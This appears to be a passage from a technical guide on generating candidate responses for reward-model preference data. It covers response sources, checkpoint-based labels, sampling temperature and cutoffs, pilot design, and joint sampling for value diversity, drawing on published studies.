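### The policy's own family or outside models

The exception is Baichuan, the Chinese company that released the Baichuan 2 model family in 2023, which did report a result for reward models. It found that responses from other open datasets and proprietary models did not improve the reward model's accuracy, so it used only responses from its own models, of different sizes and at different stages.

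A plausible reason is that a reward model has to rank the policy's responses, and comparisons between two outside models may depend on faults that the policy doesn't have. But if the test pairs come from the developer's own models, they only show whether outside responses improve accuracy on familiar candidates. They would miss any benefit on responses unlike the current ones, which the policy might start to generate later in RL. One result from 2023 is also weak evidence for a general rule.

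Li and Khashabi (2025) provide more detailed evidence on DPO in *SIMPLEMIX*. They kept the training method fixed and changed only the source of the responses. They started from two open models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 Instruct and the SFT version of Tülu 3. They took outside responses from existing datasets such as UltraFeedback, which pairs 60,000 prompts with responses from models ranging from GPT-4 down to open ones with 7 billion parameters. They sampled the policy's own responses from the starting checkpoint. An open reward model served as the judge.

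With Llama, the better source depended on the task. Li and Khashabi measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, on the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts. Compared with training on outside responses, training on the model's own responses gave a win rate 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 higher in coding, but 2.9 lower in creative writing and 3.3 lower in personal recommendations. The advantage in mathematics and coding did not grow with response length, so length doesn't explain it.

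They then combined the two sources in equal parts, keeping the total number of pairs the same. These are the overall win rates:

| Starting model | Dataset | Before DPO | Outside responses | Own responses | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
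| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The mix did best in all four cases, and the two pure sources were within about a point of each other. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points in their summary, but that figure matches only the Tülu rows. Averaged over all four rows, the mix beats the mean of the two pure sources by 4.5 points. When they varied the proportions on UltraFeedback, equal parts again gave the best result for both models.

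Outside responses may have helped more because they were good than because they were different. To test diversity by itself, Li and Khashabi asked Llama for several responses to each prompt, instructing it each time to answer differently. DPO on these responses produced a win rate of 21.4%, worse than the untrained model's 24.4%. The responses were mostly poor, with an average judge score of −10.75, compared with −3.39 for the equal mix.

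A filtering experiment by Li and Khashabi supports this. They kept between 10% and 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs, selected by one of four criteria: the total reward of the two responses, the gap between their rewards, how probable they were under the starting model, or how different they were from each other. Selecting by total reward gave the best policy at every size except 50%. Mixing the best 40% of these outside pairs with an equal amount of the model's own data worked better than the unfiltered mix.

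These results should be applied cautiously to reward models, because DPO both learns from the comparison and changes the policy's probability of generating each response. The second effect makes a high-quality chosen response valuable even if the comparison is uninformative, but it can also cause trouble when the policy would almost never generate the responses. NVIDIA, whose preference data came from models other than the one it was training, added an SFT loss on the chosen responses to keep the policy from drifting away from them.

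A reward model only has to score text, so a poor rejected response is still useful if the model will have to score similar ones later. Selecting pairs by total quality could remove the faults it needs in its training data. Lin and colleagues found that keeping the pairs with the widest quality gaps improved reward models, whereas SIMPLEMIX found the gap a worse criterion than total quality for DPO. The two studies used different data and models, so this contrast isn't a clean test either.

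Weak candidates can also be useful. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already generates. In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Preference tuning on these pairs made an 8-billion-parameter model perform about as well as Tülu 3, whose developers used much stronger models, such as GPT-4o, for supervision. Fine-tuning directly on such weak responses can make a model worse, so the benefit comes from the contrast between the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the idea with Qwen3 models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

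NVIDIA used Mixtral to generate the first round of fine-tuning and preference data for an early checkpoint of the Nemotron base model, and the resulting model outperformed Mixtral. NVIDIA then used that model to generate the data for the next round. The Nemotron base model was already stronger than Mixtral's, so the data can't be the only reason the new model outperformed Mixtral.

Delta learning also trains the policy directly, but its central claim should partly carry over to reward models. Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, a pair of weak responses can teach a reward model to prefer correct arithmetic to incorrect arithmetic. But if neither weak model can write a proof, their responses can't teach it to prefer an elegant proof to a merely correct one.

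It is therefore sensible to start with responses from the policy's own family at several stages of training, and to add outside responses where the family lacks something that judges might value. SIMPLEMIX suggests that such gaps are more likely in creative and personal tasks than in mathematics. The equal split is a reasonable first setting to try, but none of these studies tested it on a reward model.

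### Using the source as the label

If one model is reliably better than another, a developer can skip the judge and record the better model's response as chosen. In the worked example, this would give the right label for 92% of the pairs at δ = 2 and for 76% at δ = 1. Without a judge, the developer can label millions of pairs, but the errors fall on the prompts where the weaker model happened to do well, so they aren't random.

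The approach is older than RLHF for chatbots. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations of a task, such as playing a video game, and can then train an agent that outperforms the best demonstration. The ranking can come from watching an agent learn and assuming its later attempts are better than its earlier ones, which amounts to using the checkpoint as the label. D-REX, from the same year, creates the ranking by training a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adding increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and assuming that more noise means worse behavior.

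Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CodePMP*, applied the idea to reward models for language. They collected source code from GitHub and had a language model describe what each piece of code does. Two DeepSeek-Coder models then wrote code to match each description. The 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the chosen response and the 1.3-billion-parameter model the rejected one, without anybody running the code to see which was better. The dataset came to 19 billion tokens.

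Yu and colleagues first trained the reward models on these pairs, then fine-tuned them on smaller sets of reasoning problems with more reliable labels. The table shows how often the finished models, based on Qwen2, picked the right solution on held-out pairs.

| Size of reward model | Test | Without code pairs | With code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Mathematics (MathShepherd) | 72.3% | 81.9% |
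| 1.5B | Logic (ReClor) | 75.8% | 79.4% |
| 1.5B | Logic (LogiQA 2.0) | 75.4% | 77.7% |
| 7B | Mathematics (MathShepherd) | 87.8% | 92.7% |
| 7B | Logic (ReClor) | 86.2% | 87.4% |
| 7B | Logic (LogiQA 2.0) | 82.6% | 84.4% |

The preliminary training helped most when reliable labels were scarce. With it, 500 fine-tuning examples gave results that otherwise required 40,000. The reward models also worked on responses from a much stronger model than the two that wrote the code. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose among 256 solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, the share of correct choices rose from 75.2% to 79.8%.

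Some of this gain comes from training on more code. The training objective combined a pairwise loss with an ordinary next-token loss on the chosen responses, and Yu and colleagues tested each loss alone with the smaller reward model. When choosing among 256 solutions on MATH, the model was right 36.2% of the time with the pairwise loss, 37.2% with the next-token loss and 41.0% with both. The source labels therefore added 3.8 points over the next-token loss alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they added 2.6 points.

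Pairing the larger model's code with the smaller model's gave better results than using the original GitHub code as the chosen response, possibly because human-written code differs from a model's code in many incidental ways, so a reward model can separate the two without judging whether the code works. Code from two models in the same family has fewer of these differences. The two models' responses also had nearly the same average length, 194.5 tokens for chosen responses and 189.9 for rejected ones, so the reward model couldn't use length as a substitute for quality.

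Outside reasoning, the results were mixed. On a general benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter reward model improved from 49.7% to 94.1% on ordinary chat but fell from 52.4% to 49.1% on safety. The smaller reward model fell from 53.5% to 43.6% on chat pairs chosen to be difficult. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across tasks, but these figures contradict that. The difference in size between two coding models gives little information about which of two requests a model should refuse, so labels based on which model wrote a response only make sense for qualities in which that model is known to be better.

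Two checkpoints from one training run can provide a reward without any candidates being compared at all. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, saved an SFT model halfway through its training and again at the end. They defined the reward of each token as

r = log π_final(token) − log π_half(token)

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. A token gets a high reward if the second half of the training made it more likely. This is the log ratio that DPO uses as its reward, with an earlier checkpoint as the reference model. In one example, they changed a correct calculation of overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit while the scores of most other tokens barely moved.

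They used this reward to train four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters further by RL, on the same 100,000 prompts. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred the resulting responses to those of the SFT model in 57% to 67% of cases. When they left out the earlier checkpoint and rewarded only the final model's log-probability, the figure fell to between 44% and 51%. Log-probabilities are never positive, so summing them favors short responses, and subtracting the earlier checkpoint's values largely cancels that bias.

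Li and colleagues also varied the point in SFT from which they took the earlier checkpoint. Performance was best near the halfway point for all four models and declined on either side. They attribute the decline to early checkpoints being too weak, which inflates the rewards and makes them more variable, and late ones being so similar to the final model that little signal remains.

The halfway checkpoint in this study only supplies a baseline for scoring the final model's tokens. It generates no text, so the result doesn't show that candidates should come from the middle of SFT. The pattern resembles the table for the two-checkpoint example, where a checkpoint close to the policy gives little information per label and a distant one leaves few comparisons between good responses, but the mechanism is different. A developer choosing checkpoints for candidates would do better to measure how often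 the later checkpoint's response wins.

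## Setting temperature and other decoding parameters

One checkpoint can produce nearly identical responses, responses with ordinary mistakes, or broken text, depending on the decoding parameters, which control how tokens are drawn from the model's probabilities. Changing these parameters requires no extra training or storage, so a developer can try it before adding other models.

### How temperature changes the probabilities

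If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, sampling at temperature T uses

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The software divides the model's raw scores (logits) by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities. This raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. As T approaches 0, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and always picking it is called greedy decoding. As T grows, all the tokens in the vocabulary approach the same probability.

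Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and the model faces this same choice 100 times in a row.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 0.913 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Second | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.012 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Rarest | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Chance that two samples agree at a given step | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of rarest tokens in 100 steps | 0.07 | 2 | 5.3 |
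| Chance of at least one in 100 steps | 7% | 87% | 99.6% |

Using the same distribution for every token is a simplification, because in real text the probabilities change at every step and the model is nearly certain of many tokens, such as the second half of a word. One strange token can also derail the rest of the response. Rare tokens aren't always mistakes, since one may begin an unusual but good answer. But if they mostly are, the table shows how rejected responses change with temperature.

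At T = 0.5, 86% of pairs have no instance of the rarest token in either response. The rejected response is often a near-copy of the chosen one, and the judge's label is close to random. At T = 1, a response contains two rare tokens on average, but some contain none and others four or five. The rejected response tends to contain more, and its faults are ordinary, such as a wrong number or a forgotten condition. The reward model will later score responses with the same faults, because RL commonly samples from the policy at a temperature near 1.

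At T = 1.5, almost every response is damaged, so the chosen response is often just the less broken of the two. Pairing a response sampled at 1.5 with one sampled at 0.5 gives a good chosen response, but the choice is so obvious that the reward model learns little except that intact text is better than broken text.

Temperature acts on tokens, not on whole responses. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that it can therefore change which responses are most probable. For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, and B has one with probability 0.9. B followed by that continuation has a probability of 0.36, while each response that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. Greedy decoding picks A first, so it produces one of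 the less probable responses.

### Cutting off the tail

Real vocabularies contain 100,000 tokens or more, and nearly all of them would be wrong at any given step. Three common rules remove this tail before the software draws a token:

- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.
- **Min-p** keeps every token that has at least a fraction m of the top token's probability.

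The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and spreads the other 0.001 evenly over 100,000 wrong tokens. This exaggerates the problem, because real tails aren't even. The next table shows the chance of drawing a wrong token at a single step when the software applies temperature before the cutoff.

| Cutoff | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
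|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.1% | 32% | 91% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 24% | 90% |
| Top-k, k = 180 | 0.0002% | 0.004% | 0.08% | 1.8% |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a cutoff, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the chance of at least one wrong token in 100 steps from 10% to 88%. Top-p prevents this at 1.2 but fails at 1.5. At that temperature the right token has a probability of only 0.68, so top-p includes about 68,000 wrong tokens to reach a total of 0.9. Min-p works better at high temperatures because it compares each token with the top one. After temperature scaling, it keeps a token if the ratio of its original probability to the top token's was at least m^T. With m = 0.1, this threshold falls from 0.1 at T = 1 to 0.01 at T = 2, still far above the ratio for any of the wrong tokens.

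Slocum and colleagues used similar settings on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they had trained with DPO. They sampled at temperatures up to 1.7 with top-p at 0.9, up to 2.5 with top-k at 180, and up to 4 with min-p at 0.1. They report that responses were nearly always nonsensical beyond these limits. Without any of these cutoffs, text often became unintelligible at temperatures just above 1.

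A cutoff can also remove good tokens. If a story could begin with any of 1,000 equally suitable names, top-k at 180 discards 820 of them and top-p at 0.9 discards 100, while min-p keeps them all.

The order in which temperature and the cutoff are applied can change which tokens are available to sample. Hugging Face's Transformers library applies temperature before the cutoff, while llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, applies it last by default. With the four tokens from the first example and top-p at 0.95, applying temperature first keeps two tokens at T = 0.5, three at T = 1 and all four at T = 1.5. If the cutoff comes first, three tokens remain at every temperature, so the rarest can never appear. Two teams that both report "temperature 1.5, top-p 0.95" may therefore be sampling from different distributions.

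A top-p cutoff removes more tokens at low temperatures. At T = 0.5, the probability of the first of the four tokens rises to 0.913, so a top-p of 0.9 removes the other three and every sample gets the same token at that step. A developer who wants varied candidates at a low temperature should raise top-p or turn it off.

The maximum length is another decoding parameter to check. If it is too low, responses are cut off partway, and judges may reject them as incomplete. Detailed answers are the most likely to be cut off, so the reward model may learn to give them low scores.

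### Why the useful range depends on the checkpoint

Preference training sharpens a model's distribution, so the same temperature has different effects before and after training. If training squared the ratio between every pair of token probabilities, sampling at T = 1 afterwards would be equivalent to sampling at T = 0.5 before, and T = 2 would restore the original distribution.

Slocum and colleagues calculate how strong the sharpening can be. Suppose an SFT model is equally likely to begin an answer in either of two ways, and 80% of judges prefer the first. RL with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model has an optimal policy in which the odds of the first opening are

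(0.8 / 0.2)^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. DPO has the same optimum. Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. At β = 0.1 the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the second opening all but disappears. Actual training may stop short of this optimum.

If the two openings differ in a single token, a temperature of 10 would undo the sharpening at that token and bring the odds back to 4 to 1. But the same temperature would flatten the distribution at every other step, including those where one token should have nearly all the probability.

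Slocum and colleagues asked the DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Both ordinary samples they print are about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. At a temperature of 1.4, one sample is a readable story about a Dr. Amari and her sister, and the other breaks down into invented words and fragments of computer code. For this model, a temperature of 1.4 was high enough to change the plot but too high to produce reliable text.

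While developing Llama 2, Meta drew up to 100 responses per prompt at different temperatures and recorded the highest reward model score in each set. The best temperature differed between the SFT and RLHF models. For the RLHF model, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when Meta drew 10 to 100 responses. Meta concluded that it had to readjust the temperature as training went on.

That criterion favors high temperatures because only the best response counts, so broken ones do no harm. In a preference dataset, a broken response can end up in a training pair, so the temperature that gives the best maximum score is probably higher than the one that gives the best pairs.

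The best temperature also depends on the prompts. Slocum and colleagues drew 128 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems from another Mistral model trained with DPO and measured how often at least one was right. On easy and medium problems, a temperature of 1 worked best. On hard problems, a higher temperature gave worse results for a single attempt but better results over many attempts, because the model tried more approaches. But this model performed poorly at 1.2 in nearly all the tests, whereas 1.2 was within the best range for Llama 2.

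A developer who uses several checkpoints should therefore set the temperature for each one separately. An early SFT checkpoint has a flatter distribution, so it usually needs a lower temperature than one that has been through RL. If both run at 1.2, the early checkpoint may produce broken text while the later one still repeats itself.

### What happened at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3

Li and Khashabi, whose work on mixing response sources is covered in the previous section, also tested temperature as a way to make responses more diverse. At each temperature, they drew four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the same open reward model as before to pick the best and worst of the four as a pair for DPO. The last column is the average over eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and instruction following.

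| Temperature | Average reward of the responses | Win rate after DPO | Benchmark average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.44 | 26.9% | 60.2 |
| 2 | −10.56 | 26.8% | 59.4 |
| 3 | −10.77 | 26.2% | 58.8 |

The main run, which trained on the model's own responses sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, had a win rate of 27.3% and a benchmark average of 62.1, compared with 24.4% and 60.9 for the untrained model. Training on the higher-temperature samples also improved the win rate over the untrained model but lowered the benchmark average, so only the samples drawn at 0.7 improved both.

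Li and Khashabi also plotted histograms of the reward scores at temperatures of 0.7, 2 and 3, which show quality falling as the temperature rises. The average scores in the table fall by 1.12 between temperatures of 1 and 2 but by only 0.21 between 2 and 3, perhaps because many responses at 2 already scored close to the lowest this reward model gives. Li and Khashabi also read samples and found that most of the responses generated at higher temperatures were varied but worse than ordinary ones.

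These temperatures are too far apart to locate the best setting, which could be anywhere from below 0.7 to somewhat above 1. The experiment also used the same reward model throughout to score the responses and the policy trained on them, so it doesn't show how well a reward model would work if it were trained on candidates sampled at a higher temperature. The tests by Slocum and colleagues don't show this either. A developer has to infer the effect on the reward model from the quality and variety of the candidates, or measure it.

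### Mixing temperatures

A developer can draw candidates at several temperatures instead of one. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew a new temperature for every response from a triangular distribution with a minimum of 0, a peak at 1.0 and a maximum of 1.3. Of the 16 responses they generated for each prompt, on average about three had a temperature below 0.5, nine between 0.5 and 1, and four above 1. Most candidates are therefore close to what the model normally generates, a few are very conservative, and no temperature is high enough to produce mostly noise.

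Frick and colleagues generated 128,000 responses in this way from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and nine existing reward models scored them. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response of random rank became the rejected one. The rejected responses ranged from nearly as good as the chosen one to the worst of the 16. The study compared the nine reward models by the policies trained with them, so it doesn't show whether varying the temperature worked better than a fixed setting.

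A simpler schedule uses one low and one high temperature. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) drew half of its candidates at 0.2 and half at 0.8, with top-p at 0.9, from Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The paper used these candidates to illustrate how a finished reward model selects a response. When the prompt asked for an executive's phone number, the reward model selected an invented number from sets of 2 or 4 candidates and a refusal from sets of 8, 16 or 32.

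This improvement was on a single prompt and may have come from the number of candidates rather than the mix of temperatures. The half drawn at the low temperature may also have added little variety. In the four-token example, T = 0.2 with top-p at 0.9 leaves only the most probable token, so 16 candidates drawn at that setting could all be the same response. When collecting preference data, a developer could draw one response at the low temperature and the rest at higher ones.

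The temperature can also change within a response. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), the model first writes a short plan, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature, and then uses the prompt and the plan to write the response at a lower temperature. Changing one keyword can change the whole response, while the lower temperature keeps the sentences coherent. The paper separates the two steps on the grounds that raising the temperature of an ordinary response mostly changes its wording. It also seldom changes the values that the response expresses.

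Mixing temperatures can introduce a version of the source shortcut, in which the reward model scores responses by signs of high temperature, such as odd word choices. As with two checkpoints, drawing at least two responses at each temperature lets judges compare some pairs at the same temperature and others at different temperatures. Storing the temperature with every response lets researchers check later how often the lower-temperature response won.

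### A pilot to choose the settings

The best temperature depends on the checkpoint, the cutoff and the prompts, so a team should test its own combination before paying for a full set of labels. A reasonable pilot samples 300 prompts from the planned training mix and generates eight responses to each prompt at each of four temperatures, such as 0.7, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, with the same cutoff throughout. This produces 9,600 responses per checkpoint. Two judges then independently compare one randomly selected pair per prompt at each temperature, which takes 2,400 judgments.

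The team can compare the temperatures on five measures:

1. **Broken responses.** Count the responses that contain non-words, switch language without reason or never reach an end. A script can find most of these, but someone should also read about 50 responses per temperature.
2. **Different answers.** *Intent Factored Generation* measures variety by asking a language model whether each pair of responses is similar, grouping the responses linked by a "yes", and computing the entropy of the group sizes. Eight equivalent responses give 0, eight different ones give 2.08, and groups of five, two and one give 0.90. One wrong "yes" can merge two groups, so the team should check a sample of these answers by hand.
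3. **Average quality.** Score the responses with an existing reward model, or have judges compare them with a fixed set of reference answers.
4. **Agreement between judges.** Near-copies push agreement toward 50%, and hopeless mismatches push it toward 100%. If every pair had the most informative margin from the one-trait example, 2.4, two judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model would agree 85% of the time. A mixture of near-copies and mismatches can produce the same average, so the team should also look at the pairs themselves.
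5. **Mixed results on checkable prompts.** If a prompt has a known answer, a useful set contains both right and wrong responses. When Frick and colleagues built their test of reward models, they drew 32 responses per prompt and generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% were correct.

With 300 pairs per temperature and agreement around 75%, each agreement rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a difference of less than about 7 points between two temperatures could easily be chance. The pilot can rule out bad settings, but it is too small to distinguish a temperature of 1.0 from 1.1.

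The team can first drop any temperature at which more than 1% or 2% of responses are broken. Among the rest, it can raise the temperature as long as the number of different answers grows and average quality holds steady. If two settings remain close, mixing them is sensible.

A larger test can then measure the effect on the reward model directly. The team collects several thousand labeled pairs at each of two settings, using the same prompts, and trains one reward model on each set. It tests both models on the same held-out pairs, sampled from the policy at the temperature planned for RL. To save computation, the team can freeze the language model and train only a final layer that outputs the score, as Cho and Sun did with 2,049 parameters and 32,000 pairs. The pilot's 300 pairs per temperature would be too few even to train that layer. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 70%, each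 accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the team would need a larger test set to detect a difference of one or two points.

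## When the samples come out alike

In some pilots, no temperature produces responses that differ in substance. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) includes four samples that GPT-4o generated at temperature 1 for the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four begin with "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. A judge who would prefer a nudge to get back to work can't express that preference by choosing among them.

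### Why independent samples agree

Independent sampling means only that one draw has no influence on the next, so the draws can still be alike. If each response has a certain trait with probability q, the probability that a set of n responses contains the trait at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 4%, a set of four contains the trait 15% of the time, and raising that to 60% takes 23 samples. This assumes that q is the same for every prompt, which is the most favorable case. If 15% of prompts always produce the trait and the rest never do, sets of four still contain it 15% of the time, but drawing more samples doesn't raise that figure.

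Adding models helps only if some of them have a higher q. One sample from each of four models gives the same 15% if every model has a q of 4%. If one has a q of 40%, the figure rises to 47%. But models from different companies may learn from similar text and preferences, so their responses can differ in tone and format but still give the same advice.

### What people chose and what models generated

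Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether this happens with values, using two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, diversity and a say in decisions.

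YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked one of four short responses to each. Llama 3.3 70B had generated all the responses. In each set of four, one was the model's default answer, two expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, and one was balanced.

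The researchers scored each choice as 1 for secular-rational or self-expression values, 0.5 for balanced and 0 for traditional or survival values. They then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. Most averages were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people fell clearly on each side. The five countries looked much alike, so most of the variation was within countries.

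Next, 21 models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced response each answer fell on, and it had been right 80% to 91% of the time on the labeled survey responses. In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The models matched only 41% of human preferences, counting a preference as matched if its score was at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

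The 41% excludes every choice of the default response, which US participants picked 61% of the time. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other responses, giving that side two of the four options. When they included the default choices, scores shifted toward self-expression, although many people still fell on the survival side. The finding is good evidence that many people sometimes prefer responses that models seldom generate, but it doesn't show that 59% of people dislike what models normally generate.

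For preference data, the more useful measure is coverage, the share of candidate sets with at least one response expressing a given value. In sets of four drawn independently from one model, coverage averaged 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. Coverage didn't rise steadily with temperature when Zhang and colleagues compared 0, 1 and a setting in between. French, Italian and Portuguese responses leaned the same way as the English ones but less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values. Generating candidates in another language and translating them back might therefore add variety, but the researchers leave that for future work.

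### Drawing the whole set at once

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of that kind less likely. They do this by prompting one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Average coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although they didn't name either in the prompt.

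Generating the responses jointly helps because each one can depend on the earlier ones. Independent sampling draws a pair of responses with probability π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x), while joint sampling draws it with probability π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁). If the first response agrees to chat, the model generates the second with that text and an instruction to make the set diverse in its context. GPT-4o's joint set for the procrastination prompt included a suggestion to talk through the task, advice to try it for five minutes, and a remark that life isn't all about productivity.

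Suppose a quarter of all responses have a trait. The coverage in sets of four depends on how the trait is distributed:

| How the responses in a set are related | Coverage |
|---|---|
| All four alike | 25% |
| Independent | 68% |
| Exactly one in every set | 100% |

But negative correlation can't account for all of the improvement. If 4% of responses express traditional values, spreading them out perfectly gives at most 4 × 4% = 16% coverage. To reach 60%, at least 15% of the responses must express those values, so the prompt must also have made traditional responses more common. A developer who adopts the method therefore changes the distribution of candidates as well as how they are grouped into sets.

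Joint sampling can also leave recognizable signs in the responses. One of Llama's responses to the procrastination prompt begins "As someone who values productivity", which few people would expect from a chatbot. In several of the published sets, the first response is close to the model's ordinary answer and the later ones move away from it. Shuffling the responses before judging hides their order, but the wording may still reveal which ones came later.

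Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The prompt told the model to avoid openings such as "As a X" and to make every response self-contained. At the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three jointly generated responses and one default response, so they compared the prompted responses directly with the model's ordinary output. Because each set had only one default, they never compared two ordinary responses to the same prompt.

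### Testing the candidates in training

To test whether better coverage improves training, Zhang and colleagues used the prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 participants about values and other contested topics. The original PRISM candidates came from an earlier group of 21 models, sampled independently at a temperature of 1. They built two more datasets from the same prompts, one with independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B and one with joint sets from the same model.

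GPT-4o then picked the response in each set that best expressed one of the four values. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' responses with those of the original model. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the trained 8-billion-parameter model expressed the target value better after SFT and DPO, where 50% means no change.

| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, joint |
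|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Sampling from the 21 models helped with traditional and survival values, but much less than joint sampling from one model. The pattern was the same for the 70-billion-parameter model, where results were 64% to 87% for joint sets and 50% to 62% for the other two datasets. Joint sets even helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, which ordinary samples already express. When every candidate leans the same way, the judge often rates them as tied, and the researchers broke ties at random, so those labels are no more useful than coin flips.

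Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, joint sampling beat the 21 models in 31 of 32 combinations. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model steered toward survival values by ten examples in its prompt, without further training. The RL results are harder to interpret because the penalty for moving away from the starting model differed between datasets. For the smaller model and survival values, the penalty's weight was 0.4 with independent candidates and 0.1 with joint ones. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weight to stop models from collapsing, in some cases into answering "no" to almost everything.

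Using one judge for both labeling and evaluation is reasonable for showing what the independent candidates lack, because if a model can't learn even the judge's own preferences from them, the judge's errors aren't the main problem. On 120 comparisons labeled by hand, the judge scored 85.8% on the traditional dimension and 78.3% on the survival dimension. The evidence for joint sampling is weaker, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested only two dimensions and chose both themselves.

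Nobody in these experiments checked whether people who hold traditional values recognize their own views in the responses meant to express those values. A model asked for diverse values may produce caricatures, such as a religious answer that mentions faith in every sentence. A reward model trained on such responses could learn to score the caricature instead of the values. The survey has a similar weakness because its contrasting responses also came from a prompted Llama model.

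The win rates don't measure helpfulness, and most of the varied responses that Li and Khashabi obtained by prompting were poor. None of the PRISM experiments trained a separate reward model on the pairs, so the effect on a reward model has to be inferred from the results for DPO, which uses the same pairwise formula as reward model training.

Joint sampling works best for prompts where reasonable people want different things. Asking for diverse values in answers about how long to boil an egg would mostly add irrelevant remarks. For a prompt like that, the developer could ask for responses that differ in detail or directness, and check that all of them are still plausible.

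### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and studied more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model generated 50 responses per request at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They measured the similarity of two responses by the cosine between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts.

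In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success. Switching to min-p sampling at a temperature of 2 reduced near-identical responses, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, a two-dimensional plot of the responses showed two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

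In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the two groups, the baseline for similarity, and the conclusion about remedies. They generated new responses from 15 models and reanalyzed original responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 models.

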